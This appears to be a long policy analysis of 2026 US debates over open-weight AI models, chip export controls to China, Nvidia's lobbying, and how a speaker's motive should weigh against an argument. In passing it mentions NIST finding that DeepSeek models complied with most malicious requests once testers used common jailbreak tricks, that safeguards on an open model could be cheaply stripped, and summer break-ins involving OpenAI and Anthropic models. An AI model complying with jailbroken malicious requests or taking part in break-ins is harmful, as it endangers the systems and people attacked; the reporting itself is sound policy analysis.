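*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, The Wall Street Journal) reported that the programme covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and exempted American open models. Bloomberg reported that Chinese open models would be exempt too (*China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, The Straits Times). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, Politico) said the exemption was for lower-cost open models. The accounts are compatible,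 because a programme limited to closed American models excludes open models from any country. But the Journal and Bloomberg relied on unnamed people, and the administration had not published the framework. Xinhua, summarising the American coverage, added that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped.

The exemption gave Moonshot very little, because the programme was voluntary and a Beijing company was unlikely to send Washington an unreleased model. Officials can also test an open model once it is public, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done with DeepSeek's, although by then anyone can download it.

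American companies gained more. Executives told the Journal that skipping the tests would be risky even though they were voluntary, and OpenAI had delayed its newest models while officials finished the rules. A company publishing open weights could avoid such delays. The Taiwanese paper United Daily News, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia and Meta, which had both signed the industry letter, were invited to the meeting with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the administration had shown the framework to a few companies but not to the public.

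Bloomberg called the result a setback for Dario Amodei, who wanted compulsory tests for open and closed models alike. The result suited the signatories of the July letter, but the administration they were appealing to already disliked regulation. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that week that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it finished its process. Trump was also due to host Xi Jinping in less than two months. Lobbying probably influenced which models officials chose to test, since they had to test some after that summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. It doesn't explain why the programme was voluntary, because the order had made it so in June, before K3 existed.

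### Promotion, warnings and federal bans

On 1 September the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, advanced in Congress. It would promote the use of qualified American open models and require regular public notices about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries", according to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that accuses Washington of double standards. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes it similarly. The bill would give open-model developers official encouragement and China hawks warnings instead of a ban. If it doesn't become law before January, someone else will have to reintroduce it, because Manny Rutinel, another candidate Public First supported, won Evans's seat.

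The security case had strengthened by the autumn. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. They cited an American developer's finding that the newest open model from Zhipu, a blacklisted Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone could remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees also linked a DeepSeek model to break-ins at several South Korean banks.

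The committees compared Chinese AI models to Huawei's telephone equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think AI models will be harder to remove, because companies can rename them and build them into other products. But telephone equipment needs continuing supplies from its maker, while a company can run downloaded weights for years without any contact with China.

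*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, cites NIST's 2025 tests of the models. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8 per cent for American models. OpenAI's open model resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model, which suggests that the problem comes from how particular developers train their models, not from publishing weights. The think tank also found no public evidence that China had planted a backdoor in a model.

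The committees recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, but they did not ask Congress to stop private companies from using the models in general. An order made public in October had already barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies. The committees also wanted a national open-weight initiative with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The July signatories had asked for public computing too. Training on closed models' outputs would be harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to accept than public computing.

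Customers' dependence on Chinese models may have protected those models better than any lobbying letter did. Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese developers handled more than 45 per cent of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, by April 2026. That figure overstates their share of the market, because many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Cursor all used Chinese models, and a federal website used one of Alibaba's. A general ban would have hurt American companies immediately, while most of its security benefit was uncertain.

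Officials seem to have taken this into account. In November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that "could anger industry or Beijing", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support. Reuters found that four months after Bessent threatened sanctions, the administration had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models.

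Fear of losing to China had the most influence in this dispute, but it pushed policy in two directions. Some officials wanted to keep Chinese models out, and others wanted to help American open models compete with them. Industry's objections and its dependence on cheap models made the second course much easier. Security arguments succeeded mainly where the government was the customer. The pressure also affected companies even without a law. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore dropping Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", although its new owner, SpaceX, makes a competing model and so has its own reason to want them dropped.

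The lobbying continued into December. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance appealed to Congress, stressing lower costs across the economy. The Manhattan Institute has proposed a compromise between the two coalitions. The leading laboratories want antitrust protection so that they can cooperate against distillation, and those that claimed it would have to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Closed developers would give up some exclusivity, and supporters of open weights would accept testing before release.

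Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal law. If Trahan keeps the clause that requires a new risk assessment before weights are released, the new Democratic majority will have to decide whether to write into law the exemption that the White House gave open models in August.

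## How far lobbying decided the chip fights

Companies that defended open weights only had to keep officials from writing new rules. Chipmakers had a harder job because the U.S. government already restricted their sales to China. They had to persuade the administration to loosen those limits and Congress not to tighten them. They managed both in December 2025, when negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill and, within days, Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to put three chip bills into the next defense bill, although Nvidia and AMD had campaigned against them.

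In both years, Trump was president, Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and Nvidia led the opposition. Two cases are too few to prove what decided either one, but comparing them rules out some explanations.

### The export decisions of 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within export limits the Biden administration set in 2023. In April 2025 NPR reported that the Trump administration had shelved a plan to restrict the chip after Jensen Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Within a week Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for H20 sales to China. The company took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

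Huang did better in July, when he met Trump. Nvidia soon announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave another reason for the reversal. He said the H20 was part of a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. If so, the administration already wanted to trade the licences Huang was asking for.

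The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20, with nearly seven times its total processing performance. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and that the US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds.

Even then Huang got less than he asked for. He wanted to offer China Nvidia's most competitive chips, and Trump had seemed open to selling a weakened version of the newer Blackwell. Key Cabinet members opposed the Blackwell sale, according to The Straits Times, and China got permission to buy only the older generation.

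Commerce carried out the decision with a rule in January 2026. Under the rule, officials review applications for such licences case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The rule also made exporters certify that their sales to China would not delay American orders. Preventing such delays was the main aim of the GAIN AI Act. The bill's sponsors therefore got part of what they wanted, but as a licence condition that Commerce could drop without asking Congress.

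### How the GAIN AI Act fell out of the 2025 bill

In October 2025, the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass a defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act. House and Senate negotiators then had to decide whether to keep the act. Nvidia told them it was unnecessary, because the company would not deprive American customers of chips in order to sell abroad. The White House also lobbied against it. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the act, as did AI safety advocates and China hawks.

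The lawmakers' decision to leave the act out seems to have come from the months of lobbying before Huang's meetings in Washington on 3 December. His visit attracted most of the attention but probably didn't decide the matter, since he was already calling the decision "wise" that day. He also called the act "even more detrimental to the United States" than the diffusion rule.

Although the White House could help to keep a measure out of the same defense bill, it couldn't get a contested one in. Trump's advisers also wanted the bill to override state AI laws, a change that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz favoured, but negotiators left that out too. They did include limits on American investment in Chinese technology, which the White House accepted.

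The H200 decision is better evidence of Nvidia's influence than the failure of GAIN, even though GAIN got more attention as a lobbying victory. Nvidia wanted Congress not to pass GAIN, and most bills fail without any help from lobbyists. On the H200, it wanted the government to reverse an existing policy, and the government did.

### A 42–2 vote and a summer of bargaining

Supporters of controls won two votes by large majorities in January 2026. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January, less than a week after the run of similar posts against it on X. If the posts were meant to turn Republicans on the committee against the bill, they persuaded few, if any, of them.

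Committee votes can overstate support, though. Representative Brian Mast chairs the committee and wrote the bill, and members could vote for it knowing that party leaders, the Senate or the president could still stop it. The Remote Access Security Act had a far bigger majority but had not become law by December.

Supporters needed the defense bill again. The Senate's version included the AI OVERWATCH Act in July, according to Asianet Newsable, and also had the Chip Security and MATCH acts by early November, The Korea Times reports. The bill faced opposition for other reasons. Senate Democrats blocked it in mid-July over Trump's war in Iran. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its own version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212. House Republicans had also arranged to attach a voter-identification bill that Senate Republican leaders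 said they couldn't pass.

Nvidia and AMD went to the White House in September, as they had the previous year. They had good access. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had just sat at Trump's table at the state dinner for Xi Jinping, and Huang was about to attend a White House meeting on AI with Trump and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson. Asianet Newsable's summary of the Politico report says both that the companies wanted provisions removed from the bill and that they wanted them changed. Changing them was more realistic, because Trump had said China shouldn't get Blackwell chips.

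The administration got involved, but not in the way Nvidia wanted. On 9 November Mast disclosed that the White House had added language to his bill to limit Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. The Korea Times, citing The Information, reported that Nvidia was one of the strongest voices in Washington against such limits. Officials also gave technical advice on the MATCH Act. They endorsed none of the three bills, but supplying text for Mast's bill was very different from lobbying to remove it.

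### November and the agreement of 3 December

On 29 October The New York Times first reported that US officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang of being a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denies. Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that he had never given her confidential information and had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November.

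In mid-November, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Commerce issued an interim rule that began to close the overseas data-centre gap. Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it to do so, Eastland reports. On the 23rd, the day Huang got his job back, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, according to Lau and colleagues.

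Republican leaders changed their tone that month. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, reports that Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for restrictions and that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called new limits highly probable. It argues that the hawks won because their most effective opponent had become the clearest example supporting their case.

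The hearings gave supporters of the bills more material. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang said in his written statement that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. The Business Times notes that export law treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as knowledge, so investigators will look at what Nvidia chose not to find out. Huang also conceded that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

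The most important question for the bills that day came from Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, who asked whether the country could trust companies with its most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Scott was the last leader whose consent the three bills needed. Eastland reports that he gave it shortly before opening the hearing, so Huang's testimony there could not have influenced that decision.

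| | Defense bill of 2025 | Defense bill of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip measures in the Senate's version | GAIN AI Act | AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts |
| White House | Lobbied against | Supplied some text, endorsed none of the three |
| Nvidia | Opposed the measure to the end | Sought changes in September, accepted some limits by 30 November |
| Microsoft | Backed GAIN | Endorsed AI OVERWATCH |
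| Leaders' decision | Left out | Agreed to include |

### Why the three bills are not yet law

Congress had neither published the final text nor voted on it by 4 December. The day before, Thune had taken the first procedural step with a "shell" bill that he planned to fill with temporary government funding and possibly the defense bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, so Thune wanted the text public that weekend. Several Democrats, including Senator Tammy Duckworth, wanted the package to cut off money for the war in Iran. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described the votes as less certain than Thune did.

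According to Marketplace, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bills, put the chance that at least a couple of them would become law as high as 65 per cent. He might have gone higher a day later, after Scott's approval became public.

If the defense bill fails, supporters will have to start again in January. They would have more votes but would no longer have a bill that Trump needs. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so supporters would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The chip bills might attract that many, since Republicans wrote most of them. But members who back a bill in committee often hesitate to override a president of their own party.

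### What the companies still won

Eastland's sources say the three bills changed very little in the final bargaining. The clearest concession went to toolmakers such as ASML, which could service restricted machines already in China with US permission instead of facing a ban. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so a ban could gradually have shut down equipment that Chinese factories had already bought. Under the permission system, Washington can still block servicing, but ASML can ask for exceptions. Nobody has reported who obtained the change. The Dutch and Japanese governments had as much reason to want it as the companies did.

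The Chip Security Act's alternative to location tracking, inventory monitoring, would meet part of the chipmakers' complaint that tracking is unproven.

The ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act may cost Nvidia less than the bill's name suggests. It covers chips of Blackwell quality and above but not the H200, so for now it would write Trump's own limit into law, and the president could no longer lift that limit on his own. If the ban lasts only 18 months, as Eastland reports, the companies could be lobbying over its renewal in mid-2028.

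The 2026 bills also cover fewer countries than GAIN, a difference that mattered to the whole industry. The AI OVERWATCH Act applies its ban to a short list of countries led by China, while chipmakers said GAIN would reach more than 140 others. Mast's June version exempted trusted American companies, which would help Microsoft and Amazon, but it isn't clear whether the final text keeps that exemption.

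Nvidia's clearest loss was over remote access. It had opposed limits on Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres, and by December both a Commerce rule and the AI OVERWATCH Act included them.

### What the licensing records show

Companies' licence applications are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act lets the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclose them, and Mast did so on 19 November. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about 26 per cent, in the five months or so from December 2025 to May 2026. The announcement doesn't say how many of the other applications BIS had refused and how many it was still considering.

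Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists some of the larger approvals by seller. Outlook India adds totals for Baidu and the carmaker BYD.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | About 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | About 75,000 | About 75,000 | About 150,000 |
| Didi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
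| Baidu | – | – | 43,000 |
| BYD | – | – | 4,000 |

A dash marks a figure missing from these reports. The figure 75,000 recurs so often that it looks like a cap on what each seller could ship to each buyer. AMD did as well as Nvidia with some customers, although it spent far less on publicly visible lobbying and its chief executive had less contact with Trump. That is some evidence that these approvals followed a general policy rather than being favours to Nvidia alone.

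Four of the buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, appear on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they account for about 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 per cent. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. But some of the approved buyers were added to the list only after their licences had cleared, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law. Commerce could not have weighed those listings, though it may still have known enough about the companies to refuse.

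The committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" in some of the sales. Nvidia says the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Commerce says the January rule added significant security requirements.

The most direct evidence of influence is in how officials wrote those conditions. Commerce shared its draft terms for H200 sales with Nvidia in early 2026, according to the committee's summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. Nvidia then sought comments from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which sent back edits. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, asked Teter to join a call with several agencies and explain the Chinese companies' position. This account comes from The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*.

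Regulators often show draft rules to the companies that must follow them, and a seller can reasonably ask whether its customers will accept the terms. Inviting the buyers to edit the conditions is harder to justify when those conditions are meant to keep the chips from helping China's military. But the report doesn't establish that Commerce adopted any of the changes, and the summary comes from a committee whose chairman is campaigning for stricter legislation. Neither Commerce nor the companies immediately responded to requests for comment.

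The summary also says Kessler gave Teter permission to speak to Commerce's enforcement officials about their investigation of Megaspeed. Those officials told Teter it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open case. If the summary is accurate, Nvidia could reach the investigators, but they withheld information at least on that occasion.

Access to officials led to few sales. The committee's records list the approved orders as not shipped. By May, BIS had cleared about ten companies to buy the H200, and Nvidia had delivered none. Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had started but were very few. Beijing had discouraged the purchases, and Nvidia later stopped shipping the chip to China. At the reported price of $27,000 a chip, the approved sales would have been worth about $24 billion, and the U.S. government's 25% share about $6 billion. Those sums help explain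 why Nvidia and an administration looking for revenue wanted the deal, but neither received anything close to them.

### What a study of 98 lobbying fights found

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki and colleagues tested how often the side with more money wins. To avoid picking only famous fights, they asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, many of them obscure. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, grouped the advocates by side, and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002.

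About 60 per cent of the issues had seen no policy change after four years. Where policy did change, the change was more often large than small. Differences in the sides' lobbying budgets, campaign donations, staff and membership explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between winning and losing. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52 per cent of the time. The side with more high-level allies in government, such as the White House or congressional leaders, won 78 per cent of the time.

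The study doesn't show that money has no effect. Rich and poor groups often work on the same side, as with Microsoft and Amazon's support for GAIN, so the totals for two sides can be close even when individual members are far apart. The study also notes that existing policy already reflects past lobbying. A company that got favourable rules ten years ago can now spend its money defending them, and a study of new fights will count only the defence. A side may also have gained some of its allies through lobbying, and officials may prefer to join a side that is already winning.

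The chip fights broadly fit these findings. With White House support, Nvidia won in 2025 against some of the richest companies in the world. Nothing became law that year, and then leaders agreed to three bills at once. In 2026 the leaders of both parties in Congress favoured the bills, and no one has reported that the White House tried to stop them. But most of the study's 98 issues got little press coverage, while Huang was on the front pages by November 2026, so the study's averages are a weaker guide to such a public fight.

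### Money, access, attention and the election

Money is the weakest explanation for the two outcomes. Nvidia reported spending about 25% more per quarter on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 than in 2025, but it lost. Lobbying reports leave out other kinds of giving, though. Representative Gregory Meeks has pointed to a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards Trump's White House ballroom, which he says came months before the H200 approval. The gift may have earned goodwill, but it can't explain why Trump first changed course, because he reopened H20 sales in July 2025, before he announced the ballroom.

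Access to the president explains more, especially about exports. Trump could approve exports of the H20 and H200 without a vote, and he did so after meeting Huang. He kept supporting Huang through the scandal. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice during Huang's 11 days out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Yet Congress was moving against Nvidia during those weeks. Huang had at least as much access in 2026 as in 2025, so access can't account for the different results in Congress. The White House's decision not to fight the bills can account for part of the difference.

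Steinhauser expected a trade in which Trump would get Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers would get more control over chips. Such a trade would explain the White House's restraint, but he offered it as a prediction. The White House had also started adding to Mast's bill before Huang resigned. Another explanation is that officials disagreed with Nvidia. Treasury and the National Security Council wanted the data-centre rule, and Cabinet members had already resisted Blackwell sales in 2025.

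The scandal clearly helped the bills, since their sponsors cited it when they asked for votes, but the support already existed. The committee vote came nine months before the story broke, and the AI OVERWATCH Act was in the Senate's text three months before it. In 2025, supporters failed in the final private negotiations, after the Senate had voted for a defense bill that included GAIN. The scandal probably helped most in the 2026 negotiations, because a leader who quietly removed a chip measure that December would have had to explain why he was helping Nvidia.

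The election had a similar effect on Republican leaders. The Business Times argues that they had reason to settle the terms themselves before Democrats took over in January. Democratic committee chairs might also investigate whoever had protected the company. Party control can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans still held both chambers when the leaders agreed, and both parties had supported controls all along. The election and the scandal came within a week of each other, so comparing the two defense bills can't show which mattered more.

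Nvidia had already retreated by the time Scott gave his approval, announcing its tracking requirement and saying it supported legislation on remote access. Its lobbyists may not have pushed as hard against the three bills in late November as they had against GAIN, because Nvidia also needed to satisfy the lawmakers who were investigating it. If so, the result is weaker evidence of whether Nvidia could still have kept the bills out by trying harder.

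On balance, the evidence suggests that lobbying had the most effect on decisions that a few people could make in private. Nvidia got export approvals from Trump and got Commerce to hear its customers' views. In Congress, it could delay controls when the White House helped, but it never persuaded most members that the controls were wrong. The industry's technical objections had a more lasting effect there, since the wording on inventory monitoring addresses a specific complaint and would survive a change of president.

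If the bills become law, much of the work will move back to Commerce, which would decide which security mechanisms satisfy the Chip Security Act, negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan under the MATCH Act, and rule on ASML's requests to service its machines. Chipmakers would argue over these details with Kessler's bureau, but under closer supervision from Congress than in early 2026. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't testify voluntarily on 17 December, and from January Democratic chairs will be able to demand the drafts, call logs and licence files.

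## How much a motive should count against an argument

Nearly everyone prominent in these fights has accused an opponent of passing off a financial interest as a principle. The accused have usually replied with facts about particular laws, sales or shareholdings. Those facts are more useful than the accusations, because readers can check some of them.

### Sacks and Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post Sacks was answering, found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas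 (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

Dario Amodei replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption in SB 53, the California law it had endorsed, for companies with yearly revenue under $500 million. That is a good answer for small companies, but a weaker one for fast-growing companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. At that growth rate, a start-up with annualized revenue of $100 million would reach $500 million in about seven and a half months.

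Sacks's claim about the states is weaker. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, three advocacy groups co-sponsored SB 1047, California's earlier bill. Amodei also noted that in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium, but one company's opposition can't account for 99 votes.

In July 2026 Sacks, by then an outside adviser, made the charge more specific, writing that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to PPC Land. Amodei answered that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". PPC Land also summarizes an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that leading laboratories or their allies proposed such a ban to the administration every three to five months. PPC Land doesn't name the laboratories, so both the source and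 Amodei could be telling the truth.

When Sacks repeated the capture charge in August, Amodei said Anthropic had tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Critics later attacked his call for the whole industry to pace its development. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argued that Anthropic was the one that benefited. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, noted that the big laboratories were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models were eroding their lead. That argument doesn't fit Amodei well because, as The American Conservative notes, he asked senators for a testing and auditing regime in 2023, before Chinese open models were much of a commercial threat.

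### Lobsters, baby bumps and Jensen Huang

In spring 2025, Anthropic argued for stricter chip controls by describing smugglers "hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing GPUs alongside live lobsters" (TechPowerUp, 2025). Nvidia replied that American companies should innovate "rather than tell tall tales" about moving "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" that way.

Both smuggling stories were true. TechSpot reports that officials caught a woman entering China with 202 Intel processors under a fake pregnant belly. In 2023, Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people with 70 graphics cards and 617 pounds of lobsters. But both cases involved small parts, not the server racks that companies use to train leading models, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Despite Nvidia claims, Chinese smugglers have used live lobsters*.

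The stories also don't support Anthropic's more important claim, that documented cases involved "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of chips". Even at $27,000 each, the price of an H200, 70 cards would be worth about $1.9 million. Better evidence came later in the Super Micro indictment, which specified $510 million of servers reaching China.

When Jensen Huang was in Washington in December 2025 to argue for sales to China, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said he didn't consider Huang "an objective, credible source", adding that he was richer than the Holy Trinity and "wants even more", according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, called Huang an "arms merchant". Neither remark addresses Nvidia and AMD's argument that tighter controls would speed up China's own chip industry. Anyone can test that claim against Huawei's sales and output, whatever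 they think of Huang.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

On 19 July 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company launched publicly three days earlier. Gray Swan's tools seemed likely to supply the kind of audit data the bill would require, and the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety had helped draft the bill.

Six days later Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". The company said it took no position on the bill and would never do compliance auditing. Astral Codex Ten, which sympathised with the bill's sponsors, estimated that the stake was worth about $20 million, though valuations of such new companies are uncertain.

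The bill did not change when Hendrycks gave up his stake, so anyone who thought its audit requirement was badly designed had no reason to reconsider. But people relying on his word about how dangerous AI was had more reason to trust it.

In October 2025 Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately made similar charges against other safety advocates, suggesting that some were serving themselves or billionaire backers (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). The advocates called this an attempt to intimidate critics.

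### Claims a listener can and can't check

Suppose a company that wants tighter controls tells a senator that chip smuggling is large, based on its own unpublished count. The senator can't inspect the count, so its value as evidence depends on how likely the company would be to make the claim if it were false. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes the senator starts out thinking that large and small smuggling are equally likely.

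| What the senator hears | Chance of hearing it if smuggling is large | Chance if it is small | What the senator should then believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral analyst says "large" | 80% | 20% | 80% likely to be large |
| The company says "large" | 95% | 70% | 58% likely to be large |
| The company says "small" | 5% | 30% | 86% likely to be small |

The second result is 95 / (95 + 70), or about 0.58. The company's claim barely changes the senator's mind, because the company would probably have made it even if it were false. The same discount applies to Nvidia, which for years denied having a large diversion problem.

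Epoch AI published the method behind its smuggling estimate, so a reader who thinks investigators find half of all smuggled chips, rather than a quarter, can change that number and recalculate the estimate. Who paid for it therefore matters much less.

Motive hardly matters for the speed-of-light limit on a chip's location. Anyone can use a chip's reply time to calculate its greatest possible distance, and the result is the same whether Nvidia, a Chinese ministry or a company selling location checks does it.

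Using the limit to catch smugglers also depends on assumptions that are harder to check, including that nobody has copied the chip's secret key. If a seller of location checks says that its keys can't be extracted and won't let outsiders try, its motive matters again, but only in judging that claim.

A motive is also a reason to check the evidence more carefully. Tran and colleagues cite research finding that opponents of US tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or hadn't been peer reviewed. An interested party can also make a sound argument but leave out evidence against its position. A senator with ten minutes can check less than an engineer with a week, so Kennedy had more reason to consider who was making the argument.

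Motive matters most for outside evaluators, who would test unreleased models that almost nobody else can examine. The American Conservative objects that Open Philanthropy, which has ties to Anthropic, helps fund METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The Accenture deal is more worrying, because a company can stop paying an evaluator whose reports it dislikes. If a second team could repeat the tests, outsiders would not have to trust the first team's results.

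### When a statement costs the speaker something

In the table, the company is most convincing when it says smuggling is small, because it would rarely say so if it were false. American courts reason similarly when they admit some out-of-court statements because they were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would not have made them without believing they were true.

A statement against interest is stronger evidence only if the speaker gives something up by making it. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. OpenAI and Google sell closed models, so their signatures on the July letter looked like statements against interest. But signing committed them to very little, and it probably hurt them less than refusing would have, given the criticism Anthropic got for staying off the list.

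Amodei may also have given up little by rejecting a ban on Chinese open models. If the officials who spoke to Politico were right, the administration had decided against an outright ban a week earlier, though he may not have known that.

He has also claimed two sacrifices that would be substantial if true. In 2025 he said Anthropic was forgoing "significant short-term revenue" by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. In a post that Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduced on 1 December, he said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But he gave no figure for the lost sales, and refusing to sell to those companies also makes it harder for them to distil Anthropic's models. Outsiders can't tell when the training would otherwise have started, though an evaluator working inside the company could confirm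 the delay.

The Hendrycks case is stronger because he gave up the interest his critics had pointed to, and Gray Swan confirmed that he had. Huang's admission in December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had reached China is weaker than it looks. It hurt Nvidia, but investigators were already examining Megaspeed, and a denial would have been riskier.

### When an interested coalition is right

In Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists, the bootleggers' support for Sunday closing suggests that people will evade the ban, since bootleggers profit only if people keep buying alcohol on Sundays. Their profits don't show that the ban was a bad idea. Chip smugglers profit from export controls in the same way, and controls that some buyers evade may still be worth having if China would otherwise have bought many more chips.

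Chip controls help Anthropic's sales only if they hold back Chinese developers, and Amodei's security argument for the controls also depends on that effect. Anthropic's financial interest is therefore not evidence either way about whether the controls work.

Individual clauses are more revealing. The GAIN AI Act's limit on foreign buyers that compete with American companies abroad would have helped Amazon, but it is hard to connect to the Chinese army. By contrast, the exemption in SB 53 spares a large company's smaller rivals.

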